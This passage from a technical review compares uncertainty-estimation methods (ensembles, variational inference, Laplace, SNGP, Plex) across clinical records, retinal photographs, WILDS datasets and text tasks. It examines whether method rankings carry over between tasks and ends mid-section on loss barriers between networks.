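All these comparisons rely on averages over a test set. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* that averages can hide a lot. They used intensive care records, including MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital. Recurrent neural networks took medications, laboratory results and clinical notes as input and predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. A second task used the same records to predict the diagnosis at discharge.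 They repeated the mortality task on eICU, which covers more than 200,000 admissions across the US.

Copies of one tuned network that were trained with different random seeds but were otherwise identical had nearly the same AUROC, likelihood and calibration on the whole dataset, but gave some patients widely different probabilities of death. These differences were large enough to change decisions. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile if the risk of death is above 30%. If one copy estimates a patient's risk at 20% and another at 40%, the patient's treatment depends on the random seed, even though a benchmark would rank the two copies as equals.

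Dusenberry and colleagues also tested variational inference in different parts of the network. Applying it only to the embeddings, the layer that turns medical codes into numbers, captured the disagreement with less computation than an ensemble. This is evidence that a method requiring little computation can work on clinical records. The study looked at how uncertainty varies between patients and groups of patients, and did not test whether methods rank in the same order on records as on images.

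### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made Mehrtens and colleagues' strong shift between scanners a standard medical benchmark. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) each introduce a method that represents uncertainty as a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single average. Both papers use the same three hospitals for training and the same two for testing, and train an ensemble of five networks using Mehrtens and colleagues' procedure.

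*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) is better suited to studying transfer between tasks. It applies deep ensembles, dropout, variational inference and three less compute-intensive kinds of ensemble to the tissue slides, images of ships and CIFAR-10, with a shared code base for the main methods. However, it mainly compares two ways of representing uncertainty, and uses the methods to produce the predictions for that comparison.

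Sharing one split makes new methods easier to compare, but it carries the risk that Filos and colleagues saw in the UCI tables. The tissue data contain only 50 slides from five hospitals, and the ranking of methods changed when different hospitals supplied the training data. A method that leads on this split may have an advantage only with these scanners. The retinal and tissue results give a hospital good reason to test candidate methods on its own images, with referral included in the test, before relying on a ranking from elsewhere.

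## Pretrained models tested on forty datasets, 2022

Many hospitals lack the labelled data, time and computing power to test every candidate method on their own images. A model with dependable uncertainty estimates on almost any task would spare them most of this work. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to build one in *PLEX*, using large networks pretrained, like BERT, on large general collections of images or text. If a model's reliability comes mostly from pretraining, every task that starts from the same network should benefit.

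Tran and colleagues objected that earlier work had improved one ability at a time, sometimes at the expense of others. They wanted a single method that did well at all of them, using ordinary output probabilities instead of a special score for each task. The network still needs fine-tuning on each dataset, so "one model" means one pretrained network with one set of additions.

### Ten types of task

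| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration, selective prediction, detection of unfamiliar classes, label uncertainty |
| Robustness | Prediction on in-distribution data, under covariate shift and on rare groups |
| Adaptation | Active learning, few-shot learning, uncertainty after few-shot learning |

Label uncertainty tests compare the model's probabilities with the spread of answers from several human labellers. In active learning, the model selects which examples people label next. In few-shot learning, it gets at most 25 examples per class.

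Of the 40 datasets, 14 are for fine-tuning and 26 test the fine-tuned models under some kind of shift. The image datasets include CIFAR, ImageNet, the two retinal tasks from RETINA, aerial photographs and images of colorectal cancer tissue. The three text tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, and sorting customer requests into about 260 kinds (NaLUE).

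The image model, ViT-Plex, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Its largest version has about 325 million parameters. Tran and colleagues pretrained it on either ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled photographs, or JFT, a collection of up to four billion web images. The text model, T5-Plex, builds on T5, a language model pretrained on web text, and has up to 880 million parameters.

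### What Plex adds to a pretrained network

BatchEnsemble imitates an ensemble at low cost by letting all the members share one matrix of weights $W_0$. Member $i$ has the weights

$$W_i=W_0\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ rescale the rows and columns of the shared matrix. In the largest ViT-Plex, a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 has about 4.2 million weights, but each extra member adds only 5,120 numbers. The rank-1 method in RETINA uses the same construction with random factors.

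The Gaussian-process last layer comes from SNGP. It turns the network's internal features into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes a variance for each input:

$$v(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\bigl(I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi\bigr)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

$\Phi$ contains the vectors of all the training examples. Suppose there is only one feature, which equals 1 for the new input. If the feature was also 1 in 99 training examples, the variance is $1/(1+99)=0.01$. If it was 0 in every training example, the variance is 1. The layer therefore lowers the model's confidence on inputs whose features were rare in training.

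Tran and colleagues left out SNGP's other component, spectral normalization, because they found that a pretrained network already places similar inputs close together. This seems to conflict with the SNGP results on CLINC, where adding the Gaussian process without spectral normalization worsened the calibration of BERT, which is also pretrained.

The heteroscedastic last layer also makes the logits random, but it does so by learning how noisy the labels are for each kind of input. If people often disagree about which of two dog breeds a photograph shows, the layer can learn a wide Gaussian for those two logits. The model draws several sets of logits and averages the resulting probabilities. In principle this layer represents aleatoric uncertainty, while the Gaussian process represents epistemic uncertainty.

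For images, Tran and colleagues used BatchEnsemble during both pretraining and fine-tuning, which worked better than adding it only during fine-tuning. For text, they used it only during fine-tuning because they had limited computing power. A difference between the image and text results could therefore come from when BatchEnsemble was added as well as from the data.

### A score that averages 193 metrics

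To compare models overall, Tran and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher values better, and took the plain average, which they call the reliability score. It covers 139 metrics for images and 54 for text. Accuracy needs no change, and ECE becomes 100 minus the error in percent. For NLL, they set the worst possible value at the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability, although confident mistakes can produce a higher loss.

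Large differences in calibration can look small on this scale. A model that halves its ECE from 5% to 2.5% gains 2.5 points on one metric, which raises the average of 139 metrics by less than 0.02 points.

The average can also hide a reversal on one dataset. Here are invented scores for two methods:

| Dataset | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 96 | 93 |
| Vehicles | 94 | 91 |
| Street scenes | 92 | 89 |
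| Household objects | 90 | 87 |
| Retinal photographs | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 88.4 | 88.0 |

An eye clinic should choose Method B, even though Method A has the higher average and wins on four of the five datasets. Adding more datasets of everyday photographs would increase Method A's lead without making it more useful to the clinic.

### Different winners on images and text

Every method that Tran and colleagues added to pretrained networks had a better average rank than the plain network on both images and text, so the gains carried over in that limited sense. But the combination with the best average rank was BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer on images and BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian-process layer on text.

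The averages also hide large changes between the text tasks. The table below shows selective prediction results for the 250-million-parameter T5. As in Shifts, the score counts both the model's answers and the expert's answers to referred cases. The three shifted test sets consist of sentence pairs from new genres, rare types of request, and comments from news sites instead of Wikipedia. Ranks are in brackets, and tied methods share the average of their ranks.

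| Method | Sentence pairs | Rare requests | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 0.959 (8) | 0.862 (1) | 0.860 (2.5) |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.971 (5) | 0.820 (8) | 0.857 (4) |
| Gaussian-process layer | 0.966 (6) | 0.828 (7) | 0.855 (5.5) |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.973 (2.5) | 0.845 (5) | 0.850 (8) |
| BatchEnsemble with Gaussian process | 0.973 (2.5) | 0.856 (3) | 0.855 (5.5) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.972 (4) | 0.829 (6) | 0.862 (1) |
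| Deep ensemble | 0.960 (7) | 0.861 (2) | 0.860 (2.5) |
| Ensemble with Gaussian process | 0.975 (1) | 0.851 (4) | 0.852 (7) |

The Spearman correlation between sentence pairs and news comments, calculated from these scores, is −0.65. About one in twenty pairs of random rankings would have a correlation at least this negative. The correlation is −0.24 between sentence pairs and rare requests, and 0.16 between rare requests and news comments. Plain T5 ranks last on sentence pairs and first on news comments, although the data type, the pretrained network and most of the code are the same.

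Some of this disorder is probably noise, because the scores on news comments differ by only 0.012 and have no error bars. Dropout's success with toxic comments looks more solid, because it also had the best predictions on Wikipedia comments, news comments and the subset that mentions social identities.

Tran and colleagues suggest that detecting toxic comments requires modeling uncertainty inside the network, and not only at its last layer, because few comments are toxic and the labels are noisy. That would explain why dropout does well, but not why BatchEnsemble, which also varies the inner layers, came last on news comments.

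The ranking of the methods also depended on the size of the network. On sentence pairs from new genres, BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process scored below the plain network on the smallest T5 (0.940 to 0.953) but above it on the largest (0.987 to 0.983). Choosing a method by testing on the small model would therefore have ruled out the one that did best on the large model.

### Plex on retinal photographs

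The overall score obscures the retinal results, which Tran and colleagues report separately. They compared Plex with the best ResNet-50 networks that Band and colleagues had trained from scratch on the US photographs. The last two columns give AUROC averaged over referral rates from 0% to 99%.

| Model | Accuracy: US | Accuracy: India | NLL: US | NLL: India | Referral AUROC: US | Referral AUROC: India |
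|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, best ensemble | 91.6 | 87.6 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 95.0 | 77.9 |
| From scratch, best single model | 90.9 | 86.8 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 94.4 | 78.3 |
| Plain ViT, JFT | 88.7 | 85.5 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 94.3 | 79.5 |
| Plain ViT, ImageNet-21K | 89.8 | 87.2 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 94.1 | 78.3 |
| Plex, JFT | 90.0 | 88.8 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Plex, ImageNet-21K | 89.8 | 88.4 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 92.3 | 78.9 |

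On the US photographs, pretraining on millions or billions of web images did not help, and the ensemble trained from scratch had the best accuracy, NLL and referral score. On the Indian photographs, Plex beat the ensemble on all three. Its NLL was half the ensemble's, which suggests it made far fewer confident mistakes.

Models that ranked higher on referral in the US tended to rank lower in India, as had happened with networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation between the six models' US and Indian referral scores is −0.67. Plex's additions lowered the JFT model's referral score from 94.3 to 92.7 in the US but raised it from 79.5 to 84.8 in India.

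The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Plex. The figures for the best single model match those of Monte Carlo dropout in RETINA, but mean-field variational inference did better in RETINA on the Indian photographs, averaging 88.7 over referral rates. If that average is comparable to Plex's, as it seems to be, a much smaller network trained from scratch beat Plex by almost four points on those photographs.

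All the pretrained models still had trouble with referral in India. Their accuracy did not rise steadily as they referred more cases, so some of their most confident predictions were wrong. The Gaussian-process layer, part of the best text model, gave the lowest average accuracy across referral rates on both the US and the Indian photographs. It was also the worst of four versions on severe disease.

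### Pretraining loss and calibration

Tran and colleagues looked for one quantity that would predict reliability before any fine-tuning. A strong candidate was the training loss on JFT, which measures how well the network fits its pretraining data. Across the image models, this loss has a Pearson correlation of −0.98 with the overall reliability score, meaning that the score rises almost linearly as the loss falls. The correlation with the uncertainty part of the score is weaker, at −0.76. The loss accounts for about 95% of the variance in the overall score and 58% in the uncertainty score.

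This is the best evidence in the study that gains from pretraining carry over across tasks. But larger networks have lower losses and higher scores, so mixing networks of different sizes can produce a strong correlation even if the loss doesn't help in choosing between two methods on the same network.

Tran and colleagues correlated the loss on held-out pretraining data with each type of metric. Most correlations were high, but those for calibration metrics were weak, both for ECE and for how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Performance at detecting unfamiliar classes, which counts as an uncertainty task, correlated at 0.99 with predictive performance. The −0.76 correlation therefore probably overstates how well pretraining loss predicts the quality of a model's confidence.

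Larger models and more pretraining data reduced ECE on average after full fine-tuning. On text, the method mattered more than model size. The 250-million-parameter Plex was better calibrated on average than a plain T5 more than three times as large. In few-shot learning, neither the method nor the amount of pretraining data affected calibration much.

A model's reliability may also depend on how closely the new data resemble its pretraining data. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between reliability on a dataset and the number of training examples. Reliability was lower on aerial photographs, colorectal tissue and pet breeds, most of which are absent from JFT. They suggest that distance from the pretraining data is the reason, but differences in task difficulty could also explain the lower scores. Their few-shot results give some independent support for their explanation. Pretraining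 on ImageNet-21K, which they consider closer to the test datasets, produced better predictions than pretraining on JFT, although ImageNet-21K is about ten times smaller.

### A larger network in place of an ensemble

If a better network improves most measures of reliability, ensembles may have done well in earlier benchmarks partly for the same reason. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can match an ensemble's gains in uncertainty estimation and robustness.

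They start from the fact that, when the Brier score is not divided by the number of classes, the average score of an ensemble's members minus the ensemble's score equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes. Suppose two members give the true class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble's probability is 0.7, so its score is 0.18, an improvement of 0.08. The variance is 0.04 for each class, which also totals 0.08. The members' disagreement on an input therefore measures how much the ensemble improves on their average Brier score.

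Abe and colleagues confirmed that an ensemble's members disagree more on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, as the usual argument for ensembles predicts. However, when the individual members were equally uncertain about familiar and shifted images, they disagreed almost equally on both. The individual members' greater uncertainty on shifted images accounted for nearly all the extra disagreement.

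They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, 0.084. On a newly collected test set of the same kind, both scored 0.210. The ensemble and the wider network also outperformed a single small network on largely the same images. Their gains on each image correlated at 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about what Abe and colleagues would expect from two equally good ensembles.

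To test robustness, Abe and colleagues plotted scores on familiar images against scores on shifted ones for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. An ensemble with a special advantage under shift would lie above the trend for single networks, but the ensembles lay on that trend for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. Dropout and BatchEnsemble had no special advantage either. Abe and colleagues could not run this test with ECE, because a single network's ECE on familiar images barely predicted its ECE on shifted ones.

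Abe and colleagues' claim is only about a single network that already matches the ensemble on familiar data. It may still be consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong shift, because doubling the filters may not be enough to produce such a network. Abe and colleagues accept that finding one can be difficult, and that ensembling is a simple way to improve an existing model. Their experiments cover only photographs and neural networks, so the results don't apply directly to the ensembles of decision trees in Shifts.

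Tran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from pretrained image models. A model one size larger takes about four times as much computing power, the same as an ensemble of four smaller models, and it tended to do better than the ensemble.

Their results also show that an ensemble gains less when its members share their pretraining. A single network had an uncertainty score of 92.71. An ensemble of four separately pretrained networks scored 93.44. An ensemble of four fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network scored 92.83, which is only about a sixth of the improvement. The T5 ensembles in the text comparison all started from the same pretrained weights, which may explain why they helped so little on sentence pairs.

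Later work on language models qualifies the case for a larger network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training data at 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, and estimated by extrapolation how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. The estimated limit was 3.43 for a single model as it grows, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as models are added. Three models were enough to get below 3.43. When data are scarce, an ensemble can therefore reach a lower loss than any single model trained in the same way. This loss is a proper score, but they did not test calibration separately.

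*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a model's avoidable loss into the part that ensembling removes and the part that remains because all the members make the same errors. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the paper's fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the removable part to about 63% of its former value and the remaining part to about 52%. As models grow, ensembles therefore remove a larger share of the avoidable loss and become more competitive with a single larger model.

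Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree less the longer they train together before separating, which fits the small gain from a shared pretrained network in Plex. This makes it harder to get a useful ensemble by downloading one model and fine-tuning it several times, as is usually done. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) still treats deep ensembles as the gold standard for comparison when fine-tuning pretrained models.

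### Uncertainty on unseen datasets

Plex gets labelled examples from every dataset before its main tests. A stricter test of transfer checks whether uncertainty estimates work on a dataset the model hasn't trained on. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) did this in *URL*, training eleven methods on ImageNet and testing them on bird species, car models and products from online shops.

The new classes are absent from ImageNet, so the model can't name them and ordinary calibration scores don't apply. Kirchhof and colleagues instead used the network's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images and should be similar for similar images. For each test image, they found the image with the nearest embedding and checked whether it belonged to the same class. A good uncertainty score should be higher when the classes differ. Their metric, R-AUROC, is the probability that an image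 whose nearest neighbour is from a different class has a higher uncertainty score than one whose nearest neighbour is from the same class.

The best method scored 0.569, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An ordinary network trained on the target classes scored 0.68, so the best transferred estimate achieved less than 40% of that network's improvement over chance. The embeddings transferred much better than the uncertainty estimates. The best ResNet-50 found a correct neighbour for 48% of images, compared with 54% after training on the target classes.

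A method's R-AUROC on ImageNet barely predicted its R-AUROC on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across all methods and settings. Most of the models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet. Choosing a pretrained model for its uncertainty on ImageNet would have been little better than choosing at random. Kirchhof and colleagues selected the settings using other classes from the new datasets, so reaching even 0.569 required some labelled data from the target domain.

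Ensembles did poorly, but the version tested used ten output layers on one shared network to save computing power. Sharing most of the network probably removed much of the benefit, as the Plex results suggest. The two most successful methods were one that learns to predict its own loss and one that represents each image as a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single point.

The ranking changed again when Kirchhof and colleagues used the same models to distinguish the new datasets from ImageNet. Ordinary classifiers and SNGP did this well, but the method that predicts its own loss did not. A model can separate bird photographs from ImageNet if its uncertainty is generally higher for the birds, whereas a good R-AUROC requires higher uncertainty for the more difficult bird photographs than for the easier ones.

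One simple check helped predict which models would transfer. Kirchhof and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs and counted how often a model became less certain about the cropped version. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the new datasets. The check needs no labels from the target task, but it would still often pick the wrong model.

### Pretraining on medical images

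Plex's weak results on US retinal photographs raised the possibility that medical models need to be pretrained on medical images. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compared general image models with models pretrained on retinal photographs, tissue slides or chest X-rays. All the models had the same basic architecture, and the researchers trained only a new last layer for each of nine diagnostic datasets.

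Models pretrained on the matching kind of medical image usually had a lower ECE, with a few exceptions on tissue slides. Temperature scaling did not consistently remove this difference, and models that were worse calibrated before scaling generally stayed worse afterwards. This supports Tran and colleagues' suggestion that distance from the pretraining data matters. But the models also differ in how they were pretrained, which may explain some of the difference in calibration. The one that learned from ImageNet-21K labels was generally among the worst calibrated.

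Matching the pretraining data hasn't produced one best medical model either. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) ranks 23 candidates on 14 tasks, and no pretrained model is in the top three on all of them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, suspect that the pretraining objectives are part of the cause. Filling in hidden parts of an image, for example, may not teach a network what it needs to outline a tumour. Both studies concern task performance, so they bear on uncertainty only indirectly.

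Huang and Razavian also tested conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Smaller sets are more useful to a doctor. Medical pretraining produced much smaller sets for tissue slides and X-rays, but the model pretrained on retinal photographs gave relatively large ones despite its better calibration.

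## Fine-tuned models under real-world shifts

Most teams that use a pretrained model fine-tune it on their own data and later apply it to data that has shifted, for example because it comes from a new camera, laboratory batch or group of customers. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets in which such shifts occur naturally. Seligmann and colleagues later used six of them to compare uncertainty methods, mostly on fine-tuned image and text models. Ensembles helped a great deal on the images but very little on the text.

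### Shifts between hospitals, cameras and reviewers

Each WILDS dataset divides its examples into domains, such as hospitals or reviewers. In some datasets the test domains are new. In others they also occur in training, and the score depends on the domain where the model does worst. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and picked a score to suit the application. For wildlife photographs it is the macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, so that rare animals count as much as common ones. These are seven of the datasets, with the results of ordinary training:

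| Dataset | Task | Shift | Main score | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal, 182 species | New camera traps | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images, 62 types | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, 1,139 types | New experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor in tissue images | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
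| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | New countries | Correlation, the lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comments | Comments that mention demographic groups | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | Star rating of product reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

The other three cover molecules, wheat fields and computer code. Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that clearly hurt an ordinary model, so the collection probably overstates the damage from a typical real-world shift.

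None of the main scores in the table measures calibration, so researchers interested in uncertainty had to add their own.

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) took the networks that Koh and colleagues had released for five of the datasets (Camelyon17, FMoW, PovertyMap and the two text tasks) and fitted last-layer Laplace to them without retraining. Overall, this gave much better calibration than the unadjusted networks. It was also competitive with temperature scaling and with ensembles of the released networks, especially on shifted data. They did not try variational inference or SWAG because they expected both to take a lot of computation and be hard to get working on networks of this size.

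### Nine methods, most of them also in ensembles

Seligmann and colleagues tested nine single-model methods: the deterministic baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, SNGP, mean-field variational inference, the rank-1 method, and two less common ones, iVON and SVGD. iVON is a version of mean-field variational inference that also uses the curvature of the loss to update its Gaussians. SVGD trains several copies of a network together while pushing their weights apart. They also built ensembles of the baseline, dropout, SWAG, Laplace, mean-field and iVON networks, although not every combination on every dataset.

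The PovertyMap networks started from random weights. The networks for the other five datasets started from pretrained checkpoints: a ResNet-50 for iWildCam and RxRx1, a DenseNet-121 for FMoW, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for both text tasks. On these five datasets, Laplace and the variational methods other than SVGD treated only the last layer as uncertain.

Seligmann and colleagues set Camelyon17 aside because its accuracy drop came largely from batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At test time it normally uses averages stored from the training data, which don't fit slides from a hospital with a different stain. When the researchers used the statistics of the test batch instead, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared, along with most of the variation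 between runs. Comparing uncertainty methods on this dataset would have measured mainly how much the wrong averages affected each one. With test-batch statistics, however, the prediction for one patient depends on which other images are in the batch.

To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, they used their signed version of ECE (sECE):

$$\text{sECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

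The weighted sums of the bins' accuracies and confidences equal the overall accuracy and average confidence, so the signed error is accuracy minus average confidence no matter how the bins are drawn. In the ten-patient example, Method B had an accuracy of 0.90 and an average confidence of 0.82, so its signed error is +0.08, meaning it was underconfident.

If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7, the signed error is zero and the ordinary ECE is 0.1. This cancellation rarely mattered in the experiments because most models were almost always overconfident or almost always underconfident.

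### Large gains on images, almost none on text

The results below compare a plain ensemble with a single network on the five fine-tuned tasks. Scores are averaged over the whole shifted test set, not only the worst group or region.

| Dataset | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: ensemble | ECE: single | ECE: ensemble | NLL: single | NLL: ensemble | Fall in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8 | 75.2 | 0.140 | 0.019 | 1.514 | 1.068 | 29% |
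| FMoW | 51.8 | 56.9 | 0.353 | 0.128 | 3.503 | 2.141 | 39% |
| RxRx1 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 7.197 | 5.677 | 21% |
| CivilComments | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.207 | 0.204 | 1% |
| Amazon | 65.5 | 65.9 | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.815 | 0.800 | 2% |

On PovertyMap the ensemble was better calibrated too, but the difference in correlation, 0.520 to 0.487, was well within the error bars.

The error bars for the ensembles are probably too narrow. For the fine-tuned image tasks, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different one, so any two ensembles share four of their five members. The gains on images are far too large for this to change the conclusion. On iWildCam, most of the ensembles' in-distribution scores are nearly the same as their scores on shifted data. This looks like a mistake in the table, so only the shifted scores are safe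 to use.

Ensembles of dropout, SWAG and Laplace networks also gained little on text, but an ensemble of variational networks lowered NLL from 0.898 to 0.748 on Amazon and from 0.333 to 0.265 on CivilComments. On Amazon, it had the best NLL and accuracy of any method. Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles "yield no benefit" for large transformers is therefore too strong, though it holds for ensembles of ordinary networks, the kind most people would build.

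Seligmann and colleagues also tested how closely each method approximates the ideal that Bayesian methods aim for, by comparing its CIFAR-10 predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This way of sampling a network's weights takes a great deal of computation but becomes exact if run long enough. SWAG and dropout came closer to its predictions than a plain ensemble did, and ensembles of SWAG or iVON networks came closest. But being closer to the Bayesian ideal did not mean giving better probabilities. The plain ensemble had a better NLL on ordinary test images than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (0.174 versus 0.320), and it still led on the most heavily corrupted ones. Other researchers have pointed out that the reference samples may also be imperfect.

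### Variational inference on comments, reviews and cells

On both text tasks, mean-field variational inference and the rank-1 method were far more accurate than the baseline by the WILDS scores. Mean-field reached 53.7% in the worst group of CivilComments, while the baseline reached 42.0%. On Amazon, the figures were 52.7% and 45.3%. Seligmann and colleagues tested two simple explanations. Weaker regularization raised the baseline's accuracy on CivilComments, but not to the level of variational inference. On Amazon, dropout and SWAG also fell short of that level when restricted to the last layer.

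A weak baseline may explain much of the gain. Koh and colleagues had reached 56.0% on CivilComments and 53.8% on Amazon with the same DistilBERT network and ordinary training, slightly more than variational inference achieved here. But on FMoW, the two groups' baselines differ by only slightly more than a point. Something in the text training, perhaps the settings or stopping point, seems to have weakened the baseline, and variational inference may have compensated for it.

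The calibration results on CivilComments need even more care. In WILDS, the worst-group score is the lowest true positive or true negative rate in any demographic group, so it is computed on comments that are either all toxic or all harmless. Calibration means little on comments selected by their true label. Suppose 100 comments mention a religion, 20 of them are toxic, and a model calls every one harmless with 80% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated on the 100 comments, but it is wrong on all 20 toxic ones, where its signed error is −0.8.

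The choice between the worst group and all comments changes which method looks best:

| Method | Worst group: accuracy | Worst group: ECE | All comments: accuracy | All comments: ECE | All comments: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic baseline | 42.0 | 0.353 | 91.6 | 0.012 | 0.207 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6 | 0.417 | 91.8 | 0.007 | 0.204 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 0.197 | 87.7 | 0.152 | 0.396 |
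| Mean-field variational inference | 53.7 | 0.362 | 91.8 | 0.056 | 0.333 |

Of the four methods, SWAG is the best calibrated in the worst group but the worst calibrated on all comments, where its signed error of +0.152 shows severe underconfidence. Dropout ranks last in the worst group and first on all comments. Variational inference gets more of the worst group right, but its probabilities across all comments are much poorer than the baseline's. A moderator who needs reliable probabilities would probably prefer dropout or the baseline, while one who mainly wants fewer mistakes about minority groups has a reason to choose variational inference.

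The accuracy gain did not carry over to the cell images of RxRx1, where mean-field variational inference identified 3.8% of the treatments and iVON 0.3%, compared with 8.3% for the baseline. Seligmann and colleagues tried other priors and weaker regularization, which raised mean-field accuracy to 4.6% at most.

Mean-field did slightly better than the baseline on NLL, though, at 6.84 to 7.20. A model that gave all 1,139 treatments equal probability would score 7.04, so the baseline made enough confident mistakes to do worse than uniform guessing. The baseline's accuracy was also far below the 29.9% that Koh and colleagues had obtained with ordinary training, so results on this dataset are a poor basis for general conclusions about variational inference.

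### Whether the order carried over

The appendix of Seligmann and colleagues' study has enough data to compare how the methods rank on different tasks. The correlations below use the NLL of ten methods (the nine single-model methods and the plain ensemble) on shifted data.

| | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.88 | | | |
| RxRx1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | | |
| CivilComments | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 | |
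| Amazon | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The methods rank in much the same order on wildlife and satellite photographs (correlation 0.88), and the two text tasks agree less closely (0.63). Rankings on images and text show almost no agreement. For example, the rank-1 method is second on iWildCam and last on Amazon, while SWAG is third on iWildCam and last on CivilComments. One in twenty pairs of random rankings would have a correlation above about 0.56, so only the correlations within images and within text stand out from chance.

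RxRx1 fits neither group well. In these results, Laplace draws ten random sets of weights per prediction. With 100, Laplace moves from last to third on RxRx1, and the correlations between RxRx1 and the other two image tasks fall almost to zero.

The split between images and text may come at least partly from the type of network, since both text tasks use the same transformer and all the image tasks use convolutional networks. Either way, a team that fine-tunes DistilBERT would have learned almost nothing from the image rankings.

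Seligmann and colleagues also found that the ranking of single models often failed to predict the ranking of their ensembles. How well it does so depends on the score. Across the six methods with ensembles on both iWildCam and FMoW, the correlation between single models and their ensembles by NLL is 0.94 on iWildCam and 0.89 on FMoW, but by ECE it is −0.49 and −0.03.

The signed error explains much of the difference. Averaging several networks lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident method but can harm one that was already nearly calibrated. On iWildCam, Laplace had the lowest ECE of the six single models, but its ensemble had the highest ECE of the ensembles because the signed error went from −0.052 to +0.046. On FMoW, the single Laplace model was the most overconfident of the six, and its ensemble had the lowest ECE. Picking a method by its single-model NLL and then ensembling it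 is therefore reasonable, but picking by ECE is unreliable.

Laplace's results can also depend heavily on the implementation, so when a gain fails to carry over, it isn't always because of the task. Seligmann and colleagues found that Laplace had practically the same ECE as the baseline on the two text tasks and cut average accuracy on FMoW from 51.8% to 37.1%. Daxberger and colleagues had found it much better calibrated than ordinary networks on a selection of datasets that included all three. They averaged over the last layer's weights with a closed-form approximation, while Seligmann and colleagues drew random samples. The two groups also started from different trained networks, which Seligmann and colleagues think matters most.

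### Why the text ensembles gained so little

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning limits the benefit of ensembling. The members of a fine-tuned ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, so they may all converge to the same solution. Averaging their near-identical predictions would then change little.

The main difficulty for this idea is their own results on images, where the ensembles also started from one checkpoint, with only the last layer initialized differently, and still cut NLL by 21% to 39%. The variational ensembles on text are another difficulty, since their members shared a checkpoint too.

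Researchers can test whether two networks have reached the same solution by blending their weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in different proportions. With $L$ for the loss, the barrier between them is

$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Bigl[L\bigl(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\bigr)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Bigr]$$

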